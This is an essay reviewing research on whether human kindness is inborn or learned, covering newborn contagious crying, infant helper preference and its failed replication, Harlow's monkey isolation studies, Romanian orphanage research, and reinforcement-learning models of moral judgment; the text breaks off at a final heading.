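Within days of birth, babies cry when they hear other babies cry, and toddlers help adults before anyone could explain to them why they should. But the crying may be a response to an unpleasant noise, and toddlers who help have already spent more than a year with people who are pleased when they do. A large replication also failed to reproduce the most famous evidence that babies prefer kind characters.

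### Newborns who cry at crying

A newborn who hears another newborn cry will often start crying too. In an early experiment, the psychologist Marvin Simner played sounds to three-day-old babies. They cried most at the cry of another newborn, and less at white noise, an artificial cry or the cry of an older infant. Other researchers have repeated the finding several times. In some of these studies, babies heard four to six minutes of crying and usually became upset only after two or three.

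If babies learn this response from their own crying, as Heyes thinks, the cries most like their own should affect them most. The stronger response to babies of the same age fits that explanation. But a recording of the baby's own cry should then have the strongest effect, and *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* reports that newborns start crying sooner at another newborn's cry than at their own. This is evidence against Heyes's explanation but doesn't refute it, because people hear their own voices partly through the bones of the skull, so a recording may not sound to a baby like her own cry.

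*The typical and atypical development of empathy* notes that newborns whose mothers are depressed show less of this contagious crying. Newborns have had little time to miss out on the mirroring that matters in Heyes's account, so the difference at that age more likely comes from genes or conditions in the womb.

Some psychologists doubt that babies who cry when they hear another baby cry are responding to that baby's feelings. Ruffman, Lorimer and Scarf argued that the babies may just dislike the sound or react to its novelty. White noise is a poor comparison because it lacks many of the features that make crying hard to bear. A sound can upset people without making them feel sympathy, as fingernails on a blackboard do.

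Ruffman and colleagues tested the idea by showing two-year-olds videos of a baby laughing, babbling or crying, and a video of a calm baby with white noise acoustically matched to crying. The toddlers looked happiest during the laughter. They showed much the same slight displeasure at the crying and the noise, and they didn't react differently to crying and babbling.

A larger study found the opposite. Vreden, Renner and colleagues (2025), in *Contagious Crying Revisited*, tested 313 babies aged 10 to 11 months in Uganda and Britain. Each baby sat on her mother's lap and heard a minute of crying and, separately, a minute of laughter, babbling or a siren. The researchers edited the siren to rise and fall in loudness as crying does. They covered the mothers' ears so that a mother's reaction couldn't influence her baby, and filmed each baby's face with a heat-sensitive camera, because emotional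 arousal changes blood flow to the skin.

The babies showed more distress at the crying than at the siren, though the difference was small, about 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Their noses also changed temperature more in response to the crying, but laughter had about the same effect, so nose temperature seems to reflect arousal rather than distress. Babies whose noses changed temperature more also didn't show more feeling in their faces or voices. The siren matched only the rhythm of crying, so some other unpleasant quality of the crying could explain part of the difference.

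The study makes it harder to dismiss contagious crying as a dislike of noise, at least by the end of the first year. But by then a baby has had ten months to learn what crying means, so we can't tell from this result whether the response is inborn.

Catching someone else's distress also doesn't seem to lead quickly to concern. When researchers observed toddlers in their ordinary surroundings for *The typical and atypical development of empathy*, children under three mostly ignored a crying classmate. They may have been used to it, since toddlers in groups cry often. Still, if an inborn response turned other children's distress directly into a wish to help, it should have been more visible.

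### The helper and the hinderer

Other researchers have tested whether babies judge how others behave. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a character that tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a second character pushed the climber up from behind, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. After the babies had watched enough of these scenes, the researchers offered them the helper and the hinderer and noted which one they reached for.

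All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Medical Xpress (2007) describes two further experiments. In one, the researchers checked that the babies weren't just responding to the direction in which the characters moved. In the other, babies preferred a helper to a neutral character and a neutral character to a hinderer, which suggests they were drawn to the helper and also put off by the hinderer.

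Hamlin and her colleagues concluded that the capacity to evaluate others in this way is "universal and unlearned", as quoted in HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*. Hamlin later went further in *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013), arguing for an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and limits how later experience can shape a person's morality.

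Even if the result is sound, it doesn't show that babies are kind. The 2007 paper itself explains that telling helpers from hinderers is useful because animals need to know who might help or harm them. A completely selfish baby would therefore have good reason to prefer the helper. Concern for the climber would mean wanting it to reach the top, and a baby's choice between the other two characters doesn't show whether she wants that.

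The result may not be sound. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues argued that the babies reached for the helper because of a simple association with what they had seen happen alongside it, not because it had helped. Several other groups then failed to find the preference. In the largest attempt, ManyBabies 4, which Hamlin helped to lead, 37 laboratories tested about 1,000 babies with the hill scene. The babies showed no preference for the helper, as Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*.

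### Explaining the failure

If babies chose at random, a split as lopsided as the original study's 26 to 2 would occur about three times in a million. So something probably led those babies to choose the helper, but it could have been a detail of the original show or procedure that had little to do with helping.

Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, say the preference may be absent, weaker than earlier studies implied, or later to develop. A weaker preference is possible, since small studies tend to get noticed when they happen to produce large effects.

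Some evidence supports a later start. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), Woo, Tsang and Hamlin played recorded puppet shows to babies at home over a video call. When a bear dropped its ball, one rabbit rolled it back and another ran off with it. Afterward both rabbits appeared on the screen for 30 seconds while a voice asked "Who do you like?" Of 24 babies, 22 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Looking times averaged about 10 seconds for the helpful rabbit and 6.6 for the other. The experimenter didn't know which rabbit had helped.

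This is a clear result in a small group, but looking is weaker evidence of liking than reaching is, because people also look for a long time at things that merely interest them.

The preference also weakened when a rabbit behaved inconsistently. In the second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then differently once. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had been more helpful overall, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether there was any preference. The babies didn't look noticeably longer when the rabbit changed its behavior, so some may have missed the change. When the inconsistent act came first, the preference disappeared. Real people are rarely as consistent as these rabbits, so one-year-olds probably can't rely much on such judgments when choosing whom to like.

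Hamlin has also studied newborns, and found that five-day-olds prefer scenes of helping to scenes of hindering, according to *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be the best evidence so far that some such preference is inborn, because nobody can have taught a five-day-old much about helping. But the finding fits badly with the suggestion that the preference develops late. For both to be true, the preference would have to exist at birth, fail to show when older babies choose between characters, and then return before their first birthday. Development can follow this pattern, as when an early reflex fades before a deliberate skill replaces it, but researchers would need to show that it does here.

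The choice of puppet show may matter too. Woo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) in which babies preferred the helper less strongly when the characters were trying to open a box. In the first study to use the box, 75 percent of nine-month-olds reached for the helper, but a later team couldn't reproduce this. A poor choice of show might explain that failure, but it is a less likely explanation for the ManyBabies 4 result, because that study used the hill scene, in which 26 of 28 babies had earlier chosen the helper.

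Woo and colleagues also think that the preference remains robust when researchers average all the studies, including those that failed to find it. I would put more weight on the large replication, because an average can include only the results that researchers made available, and small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. When 37 laboratories plan a single study together, disappointing results are much less likely to go missing.

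### Toddlers who help

Helping is better evidence of kindness than crying or reaching, because the child does something for somebody else. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found in 2006 and 2007 that children aged 14 to 18 months readily help an adult who has a problem, on many occasions and without any reward. In one test, an adult carrying an armful of magazines couldn't open a door, and the child opened it.

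To help an adult, a child has to work out what the adult is trying to do and what is in the way. That is a lot for someone who can barely talk, but it doesn't explain why she helps. She might want the adult to succeed, but she might also enjoy opening doors or joining in with whatever a grown-up is doing. The experiments with rats had the same problem, since freeing a trapped rat also brought the rescuer company.

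In 2007, Warneken, Tomasello and three colleagues tested whether children help for material gain by rewarding some of them for helping. The rewards didn't seem to make them help more, which counts against the crudest version of the learning account, that children help for what they can get. But we can learn little from this about smiles and thanks, the rewards that matter most in this debate. A child who already gets all the reward she wants from an adult's pleased face may have no use for a toy.

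The argument that toddlers' helping must be partly inborn relies on their age. At 14 months, the reasoning goes, children have had very few opportunities to be rewarded for helping, so teaching can't be the whole explanation. But a general learner doesn't need many. Under the simple learning rule, if V starts at 0 and every act of helping brings a reward of 1, then after n occasions

V = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

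Suppose a child learns slowly, with α at 0.1, and hands her father a spoon once a day. If he beams at her each time, V reaches about 0.89 in three weeks. Many parents play give-and-take games with babies, ask them to pass things and praise them when they do. After a few months of this, a child has been trained to help, even if nobody has ever given her a lesson in kindness.

The calculation assumes that the father's smile is worth 1, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain kindness without inborn social drives. Shard theory and Byrnes's account could both explain why the smile is rewarding. Byrnes would also expect the child to feel some of the adult's relief when the door opens. It would help to know what she does when the adult won't find out who helped. If she wants only his approval, she should lose interest, so opening the door anyway would suggest that she is concerned for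 him.

### Why early doesn't mean inborn

The age at which a behavior appears is useful mainly because it limits what a child can have experienced, much more tightly for a five-day-old than for a toddler. But even a newborn may have had the relevant experience. By three days old, she has had plenty of time to hear herself cry but almost no chance to watch one person help another. The same age can therefore be weak evidence that contagious crying is inborn and quite strong evidence that a preference for helping is.

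The mice that responded to fights are better evidence of an innate response, because researchers knew they had never seen a fight before. Researchers can't rule out experience this way in human babies, who all survive only because somebody feeds, carries and comforts them. A response that every baby shows at the same age might come from shared genes or from the care they all receive.

Comparing cultures helps answer this question only if they treat babies differently. Vreden and colleagues expected Ugandan babies to show less emotion than British ones, because earlier work had found that mothers in some rural African communities prefer calm, inexpressive babies. They found no reliable difference in behavior. They expected the bodily response to be the same in both groups because they thought it was automatic, but nose temperature changed more in the British babies. These results give little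 reason to think that upbringing affects what babies show before it affects what they feel. They do suggest that babies outside Western homes also react more to crying than to a siren.

Suppose four-year-olds in two societies give away about the same number of sweets, but by age ten the groups differ, each giving roughly what the local adults give. Learning the local norm would be an obvious explanation for the timing and direction of this change, and genes would be an unlikely one. But the children would have learned how much to give, not necessarily to care about the other child. They might have cared equally all along, or not at all.

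This pattern would not count against inborn drives in general, because Byrnes's Approval Reward would also produce it. Children would be born wanting approval and would learn how many sweets earn it.

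## What happens to kindness when monkeys or children grow up without care?

Children who get almost no care as babies often have lasting trouble with other people, and monkeys that grow up alone do even worse. It is much less clear that deprivation makes them unkind, because researchers have mostly measured other things, such as play, attachment and attention. Even so, these cases come closer to removing social experience than ordinary childhoods do. Babies in some Romanian orphanages got little beyond basic feeding, and infant monkeys in one American laboratory had no company at all.

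### Monkeys that grew up alone

Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, studied what infant monkeys need from their mothers by giving them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even when only the wire mother supplied milk, the infants preferred to cling to the cloth one and went to the wire one just to feed. The cloth mother had never fed them, so its appeal can't have come from an association with food. Soft contact seems to be rewarding in itself, much as it was for the isolated mice that ran through a cloth tunnel.

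Harlow then kept infant monkeys in chambers where they had no contact with any other monkey, as described in *Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965). The isolation began a few hours after birth and lasted three, six or twelve months, according to McGill University's *History Module*. Afterward the monkeys clutched themselves and rocked. One of the six isolated for three months refused to eat after its release and died five days later. The monkeys isolated for a year had almost no normal social behavior left.

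Six months of isolation was enough to cause severe problems. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, report that these monkeys didn't start play or grooming with others their age, or join in when others started it. As adults they mated, fought and mothered abnormally. Zhang (2017), in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, notes that monkeys with harsh early lives tend to be less aggressive than others in infancy and more aggressive later, and that some repeatedly attack a helpless infant or try to attack a dominant male.

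The timing of isolation seems to matter as well as its length. Monkeys isolated after 18 months of age did not develop these problems, according to lecture notes from Columbia University. This suggests a sensitive period, a stage of development when an experience, or the lack of it, has unusually large effects. But those monkeys had also spent their first 18 months in company, and what they learned then may have protected them.

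### Mothers who had no mothers

Harlow's team forced some of the isolated females to breed. Most ignored or abused their first infants, and several killed theirs. *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys* (Arling and Harlow, 1967) had also reported clear deficits in basic mothering among females that grew up without mothers or early playmates.

Mothering is the closest thing to kindness that the team measured, because a mother who feeds and protects an infant is looking after somebody else. Most of these females did not become good mothers, which suggests that any inborn maternal drive needs more than a pregnancy and a clinging infant to trigger it.

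The infants still clung to their mothers' backs and struggled toward the breast for months while the mothers pushed them away. Gradually the mothers became less brutal. From the fourth month on, infants that had managed to get close received less punishment than the infants of normal mothers and had more access to the nipple. Females who had come to accept a first infant were adequate or good mothers to the next, but most of those who had abused or ignored the first for six months went on to neglect, brutalize or kill later ones.

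Harlow and Suomi think that the infants acted as therapists, and that their constant contact released maternal feelings. General learning offers another explanation. If contact with an infant is pleasant, a mother who can't escape it will come to value infants through the simple learning rule. Both explanations require an inborn reward, but the second requires only a reward for touch, not an inborn concern for infants.

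The females may also have differed from the start. Nobody randomly assigned them to persistent infants, so a female who tolerated her first infant and looked after her second may have done both because she was less damaged. Bad mothering in monkeys also has causes other than isolation. Zhang cites studies in which mothers living in groups physically abused or neglected 2 to 10 percent of infants.

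### Younger monkeys as therapists

For some years the damage looked permanent. According to the University of Oregon's *Harry F. Harlow, Monkey Love Experiments*, Harlow and his colleagues concluded that a monkey could recover only if it had spent less than 90 days without a mother, a period they equated with six months for a human.

Early attempts at treatment gave little reason to doubt this. In one, isolates that had spent six months alone met normal monkeys of their own age every day for eight months. The isolates stayed behind on almost every measure, and the normal monkeys often attacked them. But from about the fifth month, the isolates started to play with each other. They also learned to threaten each other but never threatened the normal monkeys, which suggests that they could still learn whom it was safe to challenge. Monkeys that had spent a year alone didn't recover even this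 much.

Four other isolated monkeys got heated cloth surrogates. Within a few days they were going to the cloth more and more often and showing less disturbed behavior. When the researchers then housed them in pairs, they began to play almost at once, but clumsily, and six months later they had hardly improved.

Harlow and Suomi suspected that the isolates had been given the wrong companions. Normal monkeys of the same age attacked them, and a cloth surrogate can't play. A normal infant of three or four months still clings to others, isn't aggressive, and is just learning to play. So the researchers put four six-month-old isolates together with four normal infants half their age, at first for two hours a day, three days a week.

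The isolates huddled in a corner, and the younger monkeys walked over and clung to them. Within a week the isolates were clinging back, and within two weeks they were returning attempts to play, though both took about a month in a larger, less familiar playroom. By age one, the isolates explored, moved about and played nearly as often as the younger monkeys. *Monkey Psychiatrists*, an abstract on the same treatment, also reports that the isolates played normally for their age within six months. The experiment was very small and had no untreated isolates for comparison, but earlier isolates had done so much worse that luck probably doesn't explain the recovery.

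All four isolates were male and all four therapists were female. Young male rhesus monkeys mostly wrestle and pretend to bite, while females mostly chase each other and seldom touch. The therapists played only the female way, yet the isolates ended up playing mainly like males, so they can't have learned this by copying the therapists. They might have discovered wrestling with each other, since two isolates shared the playroom during sessions, but that wouldn't explain why they enjoyed it more than the chasing they saw every day. The simplest explanation is that some inborn reward for rough play had survived six months of isolation, and the isolates needed only a willing partner.

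Recovery may also be possible much later. One female who had grown up in total isolation was 12 years old when she began living with an infant therapist. Over 20 weeks, the probability that she would behave socially increased 24-fold, although her self-biting and strange limb movements didn't change. This is only one animal, and if she rarely behaved socially at first, a 24-fold increase could still leave her far from normal. But her case counts against the idea that a monkey isolated in infancy loses all interest in company.

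The isolates regained contact and play, but in none of these experiments did anyone test whether a recovered monkey would help another.

### A trial in Bucharest

Researchers could not isolate children as Harlow isolated monkeys, but a team in Romania could randomly assign some children to better care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, aged 6 to 31 months, with an average age of 22 months. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* explains that the researchers drew names from a hat to decide which children would stay in the institutions and which would go to foster families the project had found and trained. The researchers also recruited 72 children of the same ages who had always lived with their own families.

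Children were assigned to foster families at random, so the two groups should have been similar on average in their genes and in how adults had treated them until then. Later differences between the groups are therefore good evidence of the effects of foster care. The comparison with the 72 other children is weaker because children who end up in institutions may differ from other children in many ways, including their health before birth.

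The researchers let children in the second group leave the institutions, and many did. By about age 12, children in the trial had spent between 4 and 100 percent of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. The trial therefore compares children placed in foster care early with children who joined families later or not at all, which probably makes the benefits of a family look smaller than they are.

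The result most directly relevant to kindness concerns callous-unemotional traits, a pattern of low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling. Humphreys and colleagues asked the children's caregivers to rate these traits at age 12. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a review, reports that the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but that children in the institutional group were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high traits.

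These two results can both be right if foster care makes little difference to most children but prevents serious callousness in a few. But a large ratio can also come from very few children. If, to use invented numbers, each group had 50 children, and one in the foster group and seven in the other scored above the cut-off, the ratio would be seven, but the difference would be only six children. The adults who rated the children probably also knew their histories, and may have expected a child from an institution to be cold.

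Foster care had a stronger effect on boys than on girls. In boys, the effect seemed to depend on how well caregivers had responded to their distress at 42 months, while the caregivers' warmth made no such difference. This fits well with Heyes's account of emotional contagion, since she expects children to learn from adults who respond to their feelings, not from affection in general. But the study didn't randomly assign responsive caregivers within the groups. A boy who was already less callous may have been easier to comfort, which could have made his caregivers look more responsive.

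The review also describes an attempt to teach compassion directly to teenagers in foster care, who were nearly 15 on average. After six weeks of group training, their ratings of their own callous-unemotional traits were no better than those of teenagers still waiting for the course. Six weeks is a short time, so this is only weak evidence that it is too late to learn compassion by that age.

The Bucharest researchers finished their age-16 follow-up in 2018. By then, foster care had made the adolescents less irritable (*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents*). But this may mean only that they lost their tempers less often, not that they cared more about other people.

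### The Romanian children adopted in England

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed children who left the institutions altogether. After Romania's Communist government fell in 1989, British families adopted many children from its orphanages, where conditions ranged "from poor to appalling", according to *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant*. The children had little personal attention, little to do, and poor food and hygiene. The study enrolled 165 of them, along with 52 children who had not suffered such deprivation and were adopted within Britain before the age of six months.

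Most of the Romanian children had entered an institution within weeks of birth, and hardly any had left before 1989. It is therefore unlikely that staff had sent them there because of existing problems, or that families had picked out the healthiest children early on. *Do natural experiments have an important future* argues that this largely removes two common worries about studies of deprivation: that the children differed beforehand, and that their problems caused the deprivation.

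The children arrived badly stunted and far behind in their development, but many had largely caught up by age six. How they did after that depended heavily on how long they had spent in an institution. Those who had spent less than six months there had about as few problems as the British adoptees. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* describes problems at ages 11 and 15 as rising abruptly once a stay reached about six months, rather than gradually with its length.

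A substantial minority of the children with more than six months of deprivation had rather specific difficulties. One was quasi-autism, the researchers' term for a pattern of autistic-like behavior. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that 26 of these 101 children had shown it in childhood. Some of the rest had other problems. Another difficulty was disinhibited social engagement, in which a child is as friendly with strangers as with people she knows, and may wander off with an adult she has just met.

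Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 that, as adults, people with more than six months of deprivation still had autistic-like symptoms, trouble with attention, emotional problems and too little reserve with strangers, but their intelligence was no longer lower.

The threshold is hard to interpret because nearly all the children entered institutions soon after birth, so a child who left after eight months was also about eight months old. Perhaps babies need affectionate care by about six months for some part of their development to go well, or perhaps spending more than six months in such institutions would do the same harm at any age. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to study children who entered the same institutions at two or three years old and stayed for similar lengths of time.

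### How much of this is about kindness?

Little of the research on monkeys and children raised without care measures kindness itself, and what it does measure is easy to confuse with kindness. Attachment concerns whom a child turns to when she is frightened, and a child can be devoted to her mother while ignoring everyone else's troubles. A child with poor attention may not notice that someone is crying, and one with low intelligence may notice but not work out what would help, though either could care a great deal. A child who hugs every visitor may only want attention, even if she seems kind.

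Callous-unemotional ratings come closest to measuring kindness because they cover guilt and empathy, but they reflect an adult's opinion of the child. None of the Bucharest or adoptee results described here comes from watching children help or share.

### Three ways to explain the damage

There are at least three explanations for how deprivation affects social behavior, and they make different predictions. An inborn social drive may need early experience to mature, just as a baby's vision needs light. Or the drive may survive, so that the child still wants company or cares about others but hasn't learned whom to seek out or care for. Finally, deprivation may harm the brain and body so widely that social behavior suffers along with everything else.

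| | If the drive must mature | If only its targets are missing | If the damage is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in others straight after deprivation | Weak | Present but badly directed | Weak, like other interests |
| Effect of good company later on | Small once the sensitive period is over | Large at almost any age | Depends on recovery in general |
| Intelligence | Can be normal | Can be normal | Low |

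The simplest version of the general-damage explanation doesn't fit the adoptees, whose intelligence recovered while their social difficulties continued. It fits the monkeys only slightly better. Gluck, Harlow and Schiltz (1973), in *Differential effect of early enrichment and deprivation on learning*, found that monkeys from enriched surroundings did better than partly isolated ones on complex puzzles, but not on simpler tests of telling two things apart or remembering across a delay. If isolation had damaged the whole brain, the partly isolated monkeys should have done worse on the simpler tests too.

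Deprivation clearly harms more than social life. In *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity*, Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012) studied the health records of 231 monkeys that researchers had assigned at birth to grow up with their mothers, with other infants, or with a surrogate and some time among other infants. Growing up without a mother harmed the monkeys' later health, and a normal social life afterward did not make up for it. In Bucharest, researchers found that early deprivation disrupted children's associative learning, and that this disruption was one way deprivation led to depression and social problems. This complicates any test of Heyes's theory, because a neglected child who doesn't catch other people's feelings may have lacked the experiences that teach children to do so, or may have had trouble learning from the experiences she did get.

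The monkeys fit the second explanation best. Isolated monkeys clung to cloth within days and to a gentle companion within a week, and the males began to play in a way nobody had shown them. A drive that had failed to mature probably wouldn't have appeared so quickly. The monkeys first reacted to others by huddling in a corner, but fear could have hidden an existing interest in company. A surviving drive fits Byrnes's account, but these results concern company, touch and play rather than care for others. Only the mothers had to look after another animal, and they needed months of contact before they did.

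Friendliness toward strangers also looks like a drive that survived but lacks its proper targets. General learning can explain how it starts. In an institution with changing staff, a child can get attention by approaching any adult, so she would learn to value adults in general. After adoption, her parents provide most of her comfort, so she might be expected to learn to prefer them to strangers. But in some adoptees, the friendliness lasted into adulthood. General learning could explain this too, because strangers are usually nice to a friendly child and so keep rewarding her.

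The adoptees' other problems give more support to the first explanation, because they persisted after years in good homes and were rare in children who had left before six months. The monkeys that spent a year alone and then failed to recover among others their age also fit it, though Harlow and Suomi showed that the choice of company matters a great deal for monkeys isolated for six months. But a sensitive period doesn't show that the drive itself is inborn, because learned abilities, such as speaking English, are also easiest to acquire when young.

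Researchers could study what happens to kindness by comparing how adults from these studies treat family, friends and strangers who are in trouble, in private and with nothing to gain. If their concern for others never matured, they should help everyone less, including the people they love. If it matured but they never learned whom to direct it at, they should help readily but make odd choices about whom to help. If attention or emotional problems make them help less, those without such problems should help as much as anyone else.

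## How do people learn moral values from reward, punishment and approval?

A boy pushes another child at nursery. The child screams, a teacher tells the boy off, and for a while nobody will play with him. Reinforcement learning models describe how such experiences could teach him values that last into adulthood. These models explain fairly well why people dislike doing harm, but leave it unclear why people care whether others come to harm.

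### Three ways to value an action

Cushman (2013) and Crockett's *Models of morality* (2013) both apply machine learning's distinction between model-free and model-based learning to morality. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each kind of situation and adjusts it by the simple learning rule. The value reflects how well the action has turned out in the past, but the learner has no record of why. A model-based learner knows what leads to what, so it can work out the likely outcomes of each option and pick the option with the best outcomes. This takes much more computation, but the learner can change its choice as soon as it learns a new fact.

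Rats seem to use both model-free and model-based learning. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it elsewhere until it is full, and then return it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again even though it no longer wants food, as if pressing had become valuable in itself. Under other conditions its behavior fits model-based learning better.

Model-free learning can also pass value from later steps to earlier ones, because it treats the value of a later step as a reward. Cushman describes monkeys that received juice after a visual signal. At first their dopamine neurons fired when the juice arrived, but once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the neurons fired at the signal instead. A parent's smile could acquire value in the same way if it regularly came before a hug.

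Crockett adds a third, Pavlovian system, which produces inborn reflexes of approach and withdrawal. People can learn what to expect harm from, but their reaction to that expectation, such as holding still, is fixed.

### Refusing to push

Philosophers and psychologists often use an imaginary case to study moral judgment. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. You are on a footbridge next to a large man, whose body would stop the trolley if you pushed him onto the tracks. Only a small minority approve of pushing him. Many more approve of flipping a switch that drops him through a trapdoor, although he dies and the five survive either way.

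A model-based system that values every life equally would favor both flipping the switch and pushing the person. A model-free system would weigh mainly against the push, because pushing people has usually led to tears and punishment, while flipping switches has not. The push also gives the Pavlovian system more to react to, since people may expect a frightened face and a scream at close range.

Crockett suggests that the brain adds up the three values and turns the total into a probability, as if each system cast a vote. If T is the total advantage of acting over doing nothing, a simple version is

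P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−T))

The values in this table are invented.

| Source of value | Push the man | Open the trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | +2 | +2 |
| Model-free | −2 | 0 |
| Pavlovian | −1 | −0.5 |
| Total | −1 | +1.5 |
| Probability of approving | 27% | 82% |

With other numbers, the formula could fit almost any pattern of answers, so the theory needs separate evidence for each system.

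The theory also needs to explain why people object less to diverting the trolley onto a side track where the man is standing than to dropping him into its path through a trapdoor, even though both involve only a switch. Cushman points out that harming the man is a step in the trapdoor plan, and suggests that people have learned to dislike adopting harm as a goal. Crockett suggests instead that people reflexively stop following a train of thought when it reaches something awful. With the trapdoor, the rescue depends on the man's death, so someone who stops thinking at his death never gets as far as the rescue. On the side track, the rescue doesn't depend on his death, so people can ignore it and still count the five survivors. If Crockett is right, some people approve of diverting the trolley partly because they have stopped thinking about the man.

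### Disliking harm without caring about the victim

People can find a normally harmful action unpleasant even when they know it will hurt nobody. In one study that Cushman describes, participants hit an experimenter's "leg" with a hammer, knowing that it was really a plastic pipe under his trousers. Others fired a fake gun at a person or hit a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed more than when they watched someone else do the same things or made similar but harmless movements. This narrowing is a sign of aversion. They expected no injury, so the actions themselves seem to have become unpleasant.

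In related research, people rated how upset they would feel if they stabbed a fellow actor with a stage knife, or saw a football player break his leg. Those most upset by harmless acts like the fake stabbing were also more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save five, even when the two sets of questions were asked two years apart. Being upset by other people's injuries predicted these judgments weakly or not at all, though it was associated with higher scores on a standard measure of empathic concern. Refusing to sacrifice one person to save five is therefore weak evidence of how much someone cares about that person.

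Habit may also explain some generosity. Cushman cites research in which compassion was a weaker predictor of helpful behavior among more religious people, perhaps because religious practice attaches value to the act of giving. Researchers could test this with a version of the experiment with the full rat, by telling regular donors that their charity now has all the money it can use. Donors who care about the people it helps should look for another charity, while those who value the act of giving might keep donating to the same one.

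Cushman's theory has critics, including Ayars (2016). One problem is that experience makes many actions, such as touching a hot stove, unpleasant without making them seem wrong. There is also little evidence for one of the theory's main predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgments when everything else is equal. Cushman accepts that learning doesn't explain every moral aversion, and thinks the aversion to sibling incest is partly inborn.

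Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, so the theory also has to explain how they learned to dislike the idea. Cushman suggests that they generalize from pushing other children when they were small, and that they learn by watching others and being told what happens. Crockett adds that imagining the consequences of an action could train the model-free system. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because almost any aversion could come from something a person has seen, heard or imagined.

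### Learning to win money for a stranger

In *Neurocomputational mechanisms of prosocial learning and links to empathy*, Lockwood, Apps and colleagues (2016) had people learn by trial and error how to earn rewards for themselves or for another person. Participants learned more slowly when the rewards went to the other person, but more empathic participants learned to earn these rewards faster than less empathic ones did.

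The learning rate α expresses the difference. In an invented example, a woman has a rate of 0.3 when she plays for herself and 0.2 when she plays for a stranger. If both values start at 0 and every choice brings a reward of 1, five trials raise the value of the right choice to 0.83 for herself and 0.67 for the stranger. With enough trials both approach 1, so a lower rate means that she learns more slowly, not that she will always value the stranger's winnings less.

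In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning whilst learning to help others*, Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021) compared 75 adults aged 18 to 36 with 77 aged 60 to 80. Participants had to learn which abstract symbols were more likely to win points. In some blocks the points became money for the participant, in others they became money for a stranger, and in the rest they were worth nothing. Participants saw only the stranger's gloved hand waving at a doorway, and they knew the stranger would never find out about their choices, so they could not hope for thanks. In *Prosocial learning* (Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, the other person was present and evaluated the participants' performance, so participants could have been working for approval.

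The younger adults in Cutler's experiment learned faster for themselves than for the stranger. The older adults showed no clear difference, because they learned more slowly for themselves than the younger adults did, not because they learned faster for the stranger. Across both age groups, the estimated gap between learning rates for oneself and for the stranger was only about 0.02.

On average, participants in the experiment chose the better symbol 75 percent of the time for themselves, 72 percent for the stranger and 70 percent when nobody received the points. They evidently learned well without any payoff, perhaps because they liked getting the answer right. Success at earning money for a stranger is therefore poor evidence of concern unless people learn better for the stranger than for nobody. The older adults learned faster for the stranger than for nobody, but the younger ones did not.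 The experiment may still underestimate younger people's kindness, because they might have tried harder for a friend.

Learning rates are also a doubtful measure of kindness. Among the older adults, those who reported less empathy and guilt learned more slowly for the stranger, as one might expect. The younger adults showed no reliable relationship, and the trend ran the other way. In *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning*, participants who were better at understanding others' feelings did better when playing for someone else, yet had lower learning rates. This makes sense if the rewards are partly random, because a learner with a lower rate averages over more results instead of overreacting to each lucky or unlucky one.

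### Likes and outrage

Approval seems to affect how people express moral views, at least on social media. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a computer program to recognize moral outrage, then compared the likes and shares each user's outrage received with how much outrage the user expressed the next day.

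When tweets expressing outrage received twice as much feedback as usual, users expressed about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day. The analysis accounted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. Users also expressed more outrage after feedback that exceeded their recent average, as prediction-error learning implies. Only one of the two groups of users expressed less outrage after disappointing feedback.

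These users were not part of an experiment, so something else could have raised both the feedback and the outrage. Brady and colleagues therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each, using an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their "new" network. Half the participants saw 9 tweets expressing outrage among the 12, while the other half saw only neutral tweets. Participants then chose 30 times whether to post an outraged tweet or a neutral one, and received likes. When outrage earned more likes, people in both groups learned to choose it more often.

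These results are good evidence that likes can shape what people post, but they don't show that approval is rewarding in itself. Participants had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible, so they had a reason to learn even if they didn't care what anyone thought of them. People can also post angry tweets without feeling angry, and can do either without caring about the victim.

### Praise as information

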